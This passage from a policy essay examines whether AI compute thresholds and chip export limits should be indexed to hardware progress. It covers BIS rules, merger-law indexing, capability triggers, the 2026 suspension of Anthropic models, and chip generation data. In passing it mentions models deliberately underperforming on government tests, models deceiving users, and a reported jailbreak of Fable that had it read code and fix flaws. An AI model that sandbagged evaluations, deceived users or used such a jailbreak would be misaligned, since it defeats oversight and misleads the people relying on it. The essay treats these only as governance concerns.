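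| Date | Allowance, million TPP | Equivalent in H100s | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 3.7 × 10^26 |
| All of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

BIS set these figures about 12 months, "or one generation", behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. The allowance was therefore based on a forecast of the frontier, and a company could read its limit for mid-2026 in the rule without knowing anything about its rivals' clusters. If the forecast was wrong, the lag would be too. If the largest clusters had grown only half as much as BIS expected, an allowance meant to be a year behind them could have ended up level with them or ahead. BIS gave figures for three years at most, ending in 2027, and cited the changing industry and security situation as the reason. It planned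 to set later figures through a yearly review with three other departments.

The rule also contained a simpler kind of moving limit. Companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could apply for permission to build data centers in most of the world, as long as no more than 25% of their AI computing power was outside those countries and no more than 7% was in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. These limits grew with each company's total computing power, which the company already knows, so no one had to estimate the industry's frontier or the price of a chip.

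None of these limits was tested in practice. BIS abandoned enforcement in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Morrison Foerster also reports that BIS formally rescinded most of the rule, including the control on model weights, on 19 November 2026. The administration had cancelled the whole framework after protests from industry and allied governments, so the cancellation is little evidence of whether the formulas would have worked.

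### The yearly adjustment in merger law

American merger law has a moving threshold that has worked for two decades. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the federal government and wait before completing it. Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million in 2000 and ordered yearly adjustments from 2005 in line with gross national product (GNP), the total income of the country's residents and businesses:

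threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year / GNP in fiscal year 2003)

By 2025 the threshold had risen to $126.4 million. It can also fall. In 2021, after the pandemic had shrunk the economy, it dropped from $94 million to $92 million. The Federal Trade Commission publishes the new figure each January, and it takes effect 30 days later.

The index is easy to administer mainly because the agency that enforces the threshold doesn't have to measure anything. Government statisticians calculate GNP for many other purposes, and no merging company can noticeably change it or plausibly dispute it, though lawyers can still argue about what a deal is worth. SB 1047 likewise took its inflation adjustment from an official index, but it left the price of computing, which changes much faster, to each developer's estimate.

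The merger threshold has also risen slowly, by about 4.5% a year on average, so a figure based on last year's economy is never far wrong. A compute threshold that doubled every two years would rise by 41% a year, and one tied to training runs that grow fourfold a year would be off by a factor of four if its data were a year old. Compute thresholds like these would need more frequent updates, and each update would disrupt more plans. A law could limit the disruption by applying the threshold in force on the day a run begins, as SB 1047 did with cloud prices.

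No statistical agency publishes an official price for a unit of AI training or a record of the largest training run. A government could create either series, but the record of the largest run would probably be easier because it requires figures from only a few companies. The European Commission already receives some of this information, since developers must notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP. To use those notifications as an index, it would first need a standard way to count training compute. Otherwise, a change in one company's accounting could move the threshold for the whole industry.

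## The case for triggers that do not rest on a compute number

A compute threshold measures only how much arithmetic went into a model, however often officials or a formula update it. Some critics therefore think indexing is the wrong fix. They would instead base legal duties on the size of the company that builds a model, what the model can do, or how people use it. The capability approach had a large test in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models because officials feared what the models could do.

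### Sara Hooker's objection

The best-known objection to compute thresholds comes from Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while she headed the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. A regulator who chooses 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP needs to know which abilities appear at that scale. Researchers relate compute to performance with "scaling laws", formulas fitted to earlier models, often fewer than 100 of them. These formulas predict how well a model guesses the next piece of a text, but they are much less reliable for predicting whether it can carry out a particular task. Writing computer code is a partial exception, since it has improved fairly regularly over a very wide range of compute. Hooker found no policy that explained why it used 10^25 or 10^26 rather than a higher or lower number.

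A fixed cut-off suits training compute poorly because its distribution shifts every year and is heavily skewed, with a few enormous models and many small ones. The distribution of birth weights, by contrast, will hardly change in ten years, so doctors can use a fixed weight to decide which infants need extra care. Rather than fix a compute threshold, Hooker would rank each year's models on an index of several measures and examine the top 5 to 10% more closely. The index could combine compute with a general performance score and tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

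This is still an indexed threshold, though it is based on a broader measure. Like a rule for the five largest models, it would leave developers unsure in advance whether they were covered. A percentile also fixes the share of models under scrutiny, so the number covered grows with the number of releases. At 5%, it would be 10 models in a year with 200 releases and 50 in a year with 1,000. And an average can hide one dangerous ability. If a model scores 95 out of 100 on a biological-weapons test and 20 on each of three other measures, its average is about 39, below that of a harmless model that scores 50 on everything.

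### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models. They argue that much of the danger lies in how a company behaves, which rules about individual models would miss. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, each far below a compute threshold.

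Regulating the company also avoids some awkward definitions. Developers constantly adjust their models, so a rule that applies to each new model has to define "new". A compute rule has to settle whether a failed and restarted run counts twice, and how to treat models that keep learning after release. Under entity-based regulation, a developer could report at regular intervals any dangerous abilities it had found in its models.

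Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A developer might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. But banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the split would be obvious with only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

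The authors expect a spending figure to need revision less often than a compute figure, and they are probably right, partly because a spending trigger, like SB 1047's cost test, adjusts automatically to the price of computing. At $3 an hour for a B200 and 40% utilisation, $1 billion buys about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, some ten times California's threshold. Salaries and experiments take up part of any research budget, so the largest exempt training run would be smaller than this. It would still grow with each chip generation, whether or not the models were safe.

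Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They think the largest developers would still need special rules, and they admit they have no very good answer for everyone else.

Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, reports that officials in the executive branch are considering a related idea, a self-regulatory organisation that would write and enforce rules for AI companies. The rules would bind every frontier developer, so the scheme would still need a test for which companies are frontier developers.

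### Revenue and compute together in state law

California and New York test both the developer and the model. In California, any company whose model exceeds the compute threshold has basic duties, such as reporting incidents. The full duties, which include publishing a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The next table applies California's tests and the $1 billion spending clause to five invented developers.

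| Developer | Largest model, FLOP | Revenue last year | Research spending | California | $1 billion clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI company | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $5 billion | Full duties | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 3 × 10^26 | None | $1.5 billion | Basic duties | Covered |
| Cheaper start-up | 1.5 × 10^26 | None | $600 million | Basic duties | Not covered |
| Rich company with an efficient model | 8 × 10^25 | $20 billion | $2 billion | None | Covered |
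| Small biology company | 10^24 | $5 million | $20 million | None | Not covered |

A developer has to pass both of California's tests before the full duties apply, so the revenue test can only narrow the group that the compute test selects. The revenue test exempts universities and small firms, as legislators intended, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and trained a very large model before selling anything. Because the law counts the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales rose sharply in February would not face the full duties until the following January. The compute test exempts a high-revenue company whose best model is very capable but took little compute to train. A law that required either large revenue or large compute would cover all these companies, but it would also cover high-revenue companies that do only modest AI research.

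### Abilities and uses

Either approach would miss the biology company. If its model could help someone design a virus, only a test of the model's abilities would reveal the problem. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, define frontier models by the abilities that make them risky and keep the definition current. Such a trigger would not need to follow chip generations, because a model that can break into a power grid is equally dangerous whether its developer trained it on Hopper or Rubin chips.

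Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that capability triggers can discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one brings the company under the law. Outside testing would reduce the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 that the government should have the power to block a model that third-party assessors find unacceptably risky (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

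Human-rights advocates are more concerned with how institutions use AI. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 describes how the Dutch tax authority used a simple risk-scoring algorithm, which needed little computing power, to look for benefit fraud. The algorithm discriminated against minorities and low-income families, and the false accusations led to unjust debts, family separations and suicides. Van der Geest wants regulators to ask who uses a system, what decisions they use it for and how it affects people.

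Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules about use can be the most burdensome. They think a 2025 Texas bill could require an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules about use also do little about a model that deceives its users. The Dutch case shows that a small system can do great harm, but supporters of compute thresholds don't offer them as a remedy for unfair benefit decisions. Transformer, for example, accepts that racial bias in AI needs other rules. The EU AI Act already combines rules for risky uses with a compute threshold for powerful models.

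### The American test of 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a capability trigger and contains no compute figure. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide how much ability in cyber operations makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing.

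The process that led to the order began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that officials also use compute, perhaps to decide which models to test first.

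On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company without a published rule. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreign employees in its American offices. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

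The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the other covers items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Neither depends on a compute figure. Commerce applied the requirement to the two models by name, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The AI diffusion rule did use a compute number, requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government had stopped enforcing it. That rule would not have covered ordinary customers anyway, because they send questions to Anthropic's servers and never receive the weights.

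Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of what prompted the letter:

- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).
- Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specifics. The company understood that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards, by asking it to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said that the technique had exposed only minor, known weaknesses, which other public models could find too.
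- David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, as Rozenshtein recounts.
- Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

The accounts disagree about how serious the danger was, but all of them concern what the models could do and who might use them, and none gives a compute figure. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 after judging that it had appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls four days later. The models' training compute did not change during this time, so a compute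 threshold could not have distinguished the models officials blocked from those they released.

With a published number, however, companies would have known whether their models were covered. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce what criteria it had used and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to selected partners, and OpenAI had agreed. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had tools to use against those that did not follow the voluntary path.

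Much of this uncertainty came from secrecy, and a capability trigger requires less secrecy. A government has good reason to hide its test questions, since developers could train models to deliberately underperform on them. It could still publish the abilities it tests for, the score that triggers the rule and a way to appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could eventually publish technical parameters for the models it is concerned about.

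### Compute as a first filter

Anthropic had already deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people when the government acted. Even a well-run capability test needs a model to test, so it can't give a clear answer until much of the training is over. Heim and Koessler argue that the measure used to select models for scrutiny must be easy to take early on, which for now rules out capability tests and user numbers. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the total without seeing the customer's code or data.

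Revenue is also a late trigger, since a company earns it after it has something to sell. Planned spending avoids this delay but misses a new entrant that can train a powerful model for less than the chosen sum. Transformer adds that testing every model for dangerous abilities, with no filter, would mean thousands of evaluations of models nobody expects to be dangerous, at a cost many start-ups could not afford.

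Ball had earlier objected, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who cuts compute will usually get a weaker and so less risky model. That holds for any given training method, but a developer with a better method can stay under the threshold without giving up capability. Caputo (2025) thinks the early warning that thresholds give is becoming less useful, because companies are relying less on scaling up pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training.

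Defenders and critics of compute thresholds are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Heim and Koessler, the leading defenders, want to use thresholds to select models for closer assessment, and would generally base any restrictions on the results. Hooker would allow compute as one part of an index, and van der Geest would combine it with ability tests and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a sensible intermediate step, a law that regulates the whole company once it has trained one model above 10^26 FLOP.

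They still differ over how much a filter may miss. A capable model below the threshold never gets the closer assessment, so a filter that leads only to testing should sit fairly low. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, a filter at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 would catch about 15 more new models in 2026. Testing all 15 to find one dangerous model would be reasonable, but requiring a licence for each would be much harder to justify. Even a low filter needs a number, and legislators would still have to decide whether that number should change over time.

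## Are chip generations predictable enough to write into a rule?

Officials can keep an export limit one generation behind Nvidia's best chip without a forecast, because the older chip's score is on its data sheet. But they need a forecast to know how large the lead will be and when the limit will next rise, since both depend on chips nobody has sold yet. A rule that raises the limit by a fixed percentage every year relies on forecasting even more. American officials once relied on a forecast for Intel's Itanium processor that turned out to be wrong.

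### Announcements and shipments

The next table lists Nvidia's main data-center designs since 2020. Prices are for the chip alone, around the time it began shipping in volume. The H100 price comes directly from Epoch AI, and the A100 and B200 prices are calculated from Epoch AI's performance-per-dollar figures.

| Chip | Announced | First volume shipments | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
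| A100 | May 2020 | May 2020 | 4,992 | 2,000 | about $12,000 |
| H100 | March 2022 | October 2022 | 15,832 | 3,350 | $30,000 |
| B200 | March 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 36,000 | 8,000 | about $37,000 |
| Rubin | March 2025 | August 2026 | 140,000 | 22,000 | Not published |

(The A100's bandwidth is for the 80-gigabyte version, which came six months after the first. The B200's price is for the slightly faster version in Nvidia's GB200 systems.)

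Volume shipments of successive generations began 29, about 25 and about 21 months apart. These intervals are fairly regular and gradually getting shorter, though three intervals are very little evidence. Nvidia describes its release schedule as yearly, but it counts refreshed versions such as the H200 and B300.

Announcements are a worse guide. Nvidia named Rubin in June 2024, gave its main specifications in March 2025 and formally launched it in January 2026, so the gap after Blackwell's announcement was 3, 12 or 22 months, depending on which event counts. The specifications also changed. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on AI hardware, recorded Nvidia's initial memory bandwidth for Rubin as 13,000 gigabytes per second, and the later figure is 69% higher.

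Blackwell also arrived late. Nvidia told investors in May 2024 that it would start production shipments that quarter and increase them in the next. In August it disclosed that it had changed a photomask, one of the templates for printing circuits on silicon, because too few of the chips worked, and it moved the increase to the quarter beginning in late October. The delay was one quarter counting from the promised increase, or two counting from the promised first shipments. Rubin, which Nvidia had promised for the second half of 2026, arrived on time. *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* (Tom's Hardware) reports that shipments began in August, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that sales that quarter reached the expected $20 billion.

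It is harder to say when Rubin reached "volume". Rubin brought in only about 17% of Nvidia's revenue in its first quarter. On 1 December Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice-president, put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month, or about 72,000 chips (박, 2026, *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*). The bank Nomura had just cut its estimate of 2026 Rubin units to 1.63 million because of production constraints (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion*). At Buck's rate, 1.63 million chips would take almost two years to ship, so he and Nomura were probably counting different things. Nomura may count chips when they leave the factory, months before they reach a customer in a finished rack.

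A rule's effect would depend heavily on whether it dates a new generation from its announcement or its shipment. If a rule had allowed exports of chips one generation behind the latest announced, the H100 would have become exportable in March 2024, about eight months before American customers could buy Blackwell chips in quantity. The B200 would have followed in March 2025, about 17 months before Rubin shipped. During those months, American customers would not have had the one-generation lead the rule was meant to preserve.

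A better trigger would be the first quarter in which a new generation outsells the old one. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell overtook Hopper in the first quarter of 2025, and that the H100 was already ahead of the A100 in the first quarter of 2023, when its estimates begin. Officials would have to get sales by product from Nvidia, but they would not have to interpret its product announcements.

### Long-run growth and single steps

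Chips improve on several measures at once, but at different rates. The next table shows how many times better each design was than the one before.

| Step | TPP | 16-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| B200 to Rubin | 3.9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Unknown |

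Adjusted for the time between shipments, TPP grew by 61% a year in the first step, 48% in the second and 117% in the third. Growth in 16-bit speed slowed from 61% to 48% to 39%, while growth in memory bandwidth rose from 24% to 52% to 78%. *Memory-Bound Inference*, by the blogger calwoo, describes a pattern in which arithmetic roughly triples with each generation and bandwidth rises by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Rubin reverses that pattern for 16-bit work, because its bandwidth grew faster than its speed. A rule written in 2024 to follow the older pattern would have been wrong about both 16-bit speed and bandwidth two years later.

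The H100 brought the largest gain in speed but the smallest gain in value. It had 3.2 times the A100's score but cost two and a half times as much, so performance per dollar rose only about 27%. Blackwell improved speed by less but value by much more. Export officials who indexed a limit to TPP would therefore have seen chip progress speed up at a different time than legislators who indexed a training threshold to price.

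Over longer periods the measures look steadier. The estimates below all come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed of a chip | 36% | 2.3 years | Chips released up to 2025 |
| Speed of a chip, including gains from shorter number formats | about 60% | 1.5 years | Since 2015 |
| TPP per dollar, average of chips sold | 49% (90% interval 36–66%) | 1.7 years (1.4–2.3) | 2023 to 2025 |
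| Performance per dollar, across generations | about 32% | 2.5 years | Since the early 2010s |
| Energy efficiency | 40% | about 2 years | Several generations |

Only the third row has a published margin of error, and it covers only the uncertainty from fitting a line to 12 quarters of data. The choice of period and method matters at least as much. The two estimated doubling times for performance per dollar differ by a factor of 1.5, and an older comparison by Epoch AI includes one as long as 4.4 years. In the newest data, growth is about 40% a year when calculated from only the first and last quarters, but 49% when calculated from the fitted line.

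Figures for energy efficiency also differ. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. It also puts the B200 at roughly three times the computation per watt of the A100, which was announced four years earlier. That is growth of about 32% a year, closer to 29% than to 40%. Nvidia says Rubin produces ten times as many tokens per unit of electricity as Blackwell, but this describes text generation on whole systems, and no index of chip speed per watt would show a gain nearly that large.

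Even an accurate average can misstate every individual year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, describes the gains in value as coming "in spurts". Performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers were mostly ordering H100s, and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over. Suppose a legislature had indexed a training threshold to this measure at the start of 2023 and correctly guessed the average growth rate, 49% a year. By the second quarter of 2024, the threshold would have risen by about 65%, while performance per dollar had risen by only about 6%. The threshold would have been more than 50% too high, and the error would have shrunk only when Blackwell shipped.

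### How shorter numbers raise the score

Much of the increase in chip speed has come from using shorter numbers. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, then to 8 bits and, for some work, to 4. As a rule of thumb, halving the length doubles the speed. TPP should cancel this gain, and it does for the H100 and B200. It doesn't for Nvidia's newer chips, because the company has added extra circuits for short numbers, so halving the length more than doubles the speed.

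| Chip | TPP from 16-bit speed | From 8-bit speed | From 4-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 15,832 | No 4-bit mode |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300, as sold in GB300 systems | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 or 200,000 |

An exporter must use the highest figure in the row, so the B300, a 2025 refresh of Blackwell, scores 50% more than the version in GB200 systems even though its 16-bit speed is the same. It costs about $42,000, or about 13% more. The B300 therefore provides about a third more TPP per dollar, but a developer who trains in 16-bit arithmetic gets about 12% less speed per dollar.

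Rubin has two possible scores because Nvidia lists two 4-bit speeds. The specifications that Wccftech reproduces give 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 trillion for inference (running a finished model). Lockwood's notes label the higher speed "sparse", the zero-skipping mode that BIS does not count. If that label is right, the score is 140,000. If BIS decided that the inference mode was dense, the score would be 43% higher, and so would any later limit based on it. A chipmaker that wanted a looser limit for its older products would therefore have a reason to dispute the classification and argue for the highest possible score for its newest.

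IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that without chip exports or smuggling, the United States would have between 21 and 49 times as much newly produced AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether one counts Blackwell's 8-bit or 4-bit speed. TPP would remove that ambiguity for the B200 but only reduce it for the B300.

This source of growth may also be running out. According to Epoch AI, chip designers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers by 2025, and formats have little or no room to shrink below 4 bits. The 60% growth rate includes those gains, unlike the 36% rate for 16-bit speed, so a law that projected the higher rate forward would probably overestimate future growth. The slowdown does not seem to have fully arrived, since Nvidia can still add circuits for the short formats it already supports, as it did with Rubin.

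### What counts as one chip

Until Blackwell, each of Nvidia's top chips had a single processor die, close to the largest that chipmaking equipment can print. The B200 joins two such dies, and Nvidia sells the pair as one chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires exporters to add up the total processing performance (TPP) of all the processing units on an integrated circuit, so both dies count. Each has a TPP of 18,000, only 14% above the H100's. Most of the increase in TPP from Hopper to Blackwell therefore came from putting twice as much silicon in the package.

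Nvidia plans to do this again with Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027. According to Lockwood, it will have four dies and twice Rubin's 4-bit speed, so each die will be no faster than Rubin's. A rule with a one-generation lag would have to specify whether Rubin Ultra counts as a new generation. If it does, the export limit would rise from 36,000 to 140,000 without any improvement in the underlying processor. BIS could reasonably argue that the limit should follow the product, since American buyers would still have one with twice the score. Performance density would hardly change, because the extra dies add area as well as speed. It is therefore a steadier measure of the silicon's quality, though it poorly reflects what the buyer receives.

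Nvidia has counted chips inconsistently. It first called the Rubin rack NVL144, for its 144 dies, and in January 2026 it went back to NVL72, for the 72 packages. The same rack could count as 72 or 144 chips under a limit on the number of chips in a system, unless the rule defined a chip.

Racks raise a similar problem. Nvidia now sells its best chips mainly in racks of 72, linked fast enough for the whole rack to work on one model. Customers gain from faster links and memory even when the chips do no more arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. An index of processing speed would miss much of that increase.

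A rack can also ship later than its chips. In July 2026 there were rumours that Kyber, Nvidia's rack for Rubin Ultra, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not address the rumour (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). If the chips were ready in 2027 but the racks were not, a lag rule would need another definition to decide whether the generation had shipped.

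### AMD, Google and Huawei

The best American chip is not always Nvidia's. AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, performed about 1,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly a third more than Nvidia's H100, and no Nvidia chip passed it until Blackwell shipped almost a year later. In that period, "one generation behind the best" would have meant AMD's MI250X, with a TPP of about 6,100, instead of Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992.

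AMD then announced a yearly schedule, with the MI325X in 2024, the MI350 series in 2025 and the MI400 series in 2026. The first two came in the planned years. But according to Epoch AI's data, the MI325X was no faster than the MI300X, and its main improvement was in memory. A rule that counted it as a generation would have raised the limit to the MI300X's score, and the American lead in TPP would have fallen to zero.

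Google's chips follow another calendar. Its TPU v6e of May 2024 had twice the 16-bit speed of the v5p, which had come out only five months earlier. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which makes these chips with Google, shipped about 65% more of them than in the second quarter and twice as much computing power. Google long kept its chips for its own data centers and cloud customers, so a rule based on chips "on sale" might have left them out, although the v6e gives its owner almost six times as much TPP per dollar as an H100. (That comparison flatters Google, because Epoch AI prices its chips at what Google pays to have them made and Nvidia's at what customers pay.)

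A limit tied to Chinese chips would have to follow Huawei's release schedule. In September 2025 the company said it would release the Ascend 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT in the fourth, the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 in the fourth quarter of 2028. The 950DT arrived in its planned quarter. The first cluster built on it, a $150 million installation for foreign customers, began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei had also planned to start renting out clusters of Ascend 950s on 30 September in China and 30 November worldwide.

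Huawei then moved up its next chip, the 960DT, which is now due in the first quarter of 2027, according to dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026). That is three quarters ahead of the original schedule and only about one quarter after the chip it replaces. The 960PR should follow in the third quarter, Reuters reports. The 960DT would have 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, a large increase for such a short interval. If officials measured China's best chip once a year, a limit published in December could be out of date by March, although Huawei would still have to make the new chip in quantity before it counted under the SCALE Act.

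Huawei has promised this early launch but not yet delivered it. Outside records of its products are also unreliable. Epoch AI's hardware data lists an Ascend 920 as released in October 2025, but the schedule Huawei published that September does not include the chip.

### Prices in a shortage

Chips can get better while computing gets more expensive. The most expensive part of an AI chip is its high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack beside the processor, and only three companies make most of the world's supply. According to Epoch AI, this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production by late 2025. Epoch AI quotes a Micron executive who called the gap between demand and supply the most significant in 25 years. Each Rubin chip needs eight stacks, and a rack needs 576. Shilov reports that in November 2026 Nvidia revised its pricing strategy for the financial year starting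 in early 2027 because its costs were rising.

Whether Rubin is better value than its predecessor, the B300, depends on its price and on the numerical precision the buyer uses. Rubin has 2.3 times the B300's TPP but only 1.6 times its 16-bit speed. If the B300 costs $42,000, Rubin is better value by TPP at any price below about $98,000, but for 16-bit work only below about $67,000. At a hypothetical $80,000, Rubin would provide 22% more TPP per dollar but 16% less 16-bit speed per dollar.

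A memory shortage affects older chips too. If memory costs raised the price of an existing chip by 20%, a dollar would buy 17% less computing, and a training threshold set in dollars would fall by the same proportion in FLOP. The shortage would therefore bring more developers under the law. Supporters of a cost formula could defend this, since the smaller training run would cost as much as the larger one had before. But a developer that had planned its run at the old price could unexpectedly find it covered.

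No published index would have shown these changes quickly. Epoch AI's series for performance per dollar stops at the end of 2025 because later sales estimates are incomplete, so its 49% growth rate excludes Rubin and any price rise in 2026. The series also uses a single fixed price for every chip except the H100, so it would not reflect later increases. The prices are estimates too. Epoch AI puts the H100's early price at $30,000 in one analysis and $34,000 in another, and both figures exclude other data center costs, such as networking and cooling.

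Export controls can also distort such an index, so an index meant to help set export limits would partly measure the effects of earlier limits. In the first quarter of 2025, Chinese buyers spent about $4.4 billion on Nvidia's H20, a deliberately slowed chip that offers less than a third of the H100's TPP per dollar. Leaving out those sales raises the average performance per dollar for that quarter by about 9%.

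### The margin of error

BIS has already written a small schedule of future increases into its chip rules. Chip factories must presume that an advanced processor falls into the most tightly controlled class unless they can show otherwise, for example with a transistor count below 30 billion. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, that limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. The limit grows by about 7% a year, far slower than AI chips improve, but an error in it would mostly mean extra checks for a manufacturer.

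A schedule for the export limit itself would have to be much more accurate. Suppose Congress had created one in October 2022 that started at the H100's 16-bit speed and rose by 36% a year to track Nvidia's best chip. The next table compares that schedule with what Nvidia was shipping just before and after each new generation.

| Date | Nvidia's fastest chip in volume | Actual speed, trillion FLOP/s | Schedule | Error |
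|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | H200 | 990 | 1,830 | +85% |
| November 2024 | B200 | 2,250 | 1,880 | −17% |
| July 2026 | B300 | 2,500 | 3,130 | +25% |
| August 2026 | Rubin | 4,000 | 3,220 | −20% |

On the two dates when a new generation had just arrived, the schedule was within 20% of the actual figure, which is good for a forecast nearly four years old. The test is lenient, though, because Epoch AI's data for the 36% growth rate already included Blackwell. But a month before Blackwell, the schedule was 85% too high, because a smooth curve cannot follow a quantity that stays flat for two years and then doubles. The same growth rate applied to TPP would have given about 51,500 in August 2026, 63% below Rubin's score.

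Shipping dates are predictable to within about two quarters, which is enough to plan around if the rule defines a shipment and ignores announcements. Scores are too irregular to forecast one generation ahead, but an export rule can instead use the measured score of a chip that customers already have. The rule would work best with a separate limit for each number format, so that a gain in 4-bit speed did not loosen the limit on 16-bit training. Officials would still have to decide at each launch what counted as a generation, so an indexed limit would require almost as much judgment as a fixed limit reviewed after every launch.

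Price is the least regular of the three over one or two years and is usable only as a long average. Even if 2023 to 2025 turned out to be typical, Epoch AI's range is wide, at 36% to 66% a year. A threshold that rose by 49% a year could be 19% too low or 20% too high after two years, and 42% too low or 58% too high after five. An error of that size could be acceptable in a training threshold, since legislators have so far chosen between round numbers ten times apart, 10^25 and 10^26. It would be too large for an export limit, because one chip generation differs from the next by only a factor of two to four.

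## Should the number rise with cheaper hardware or fall with better algorithms?

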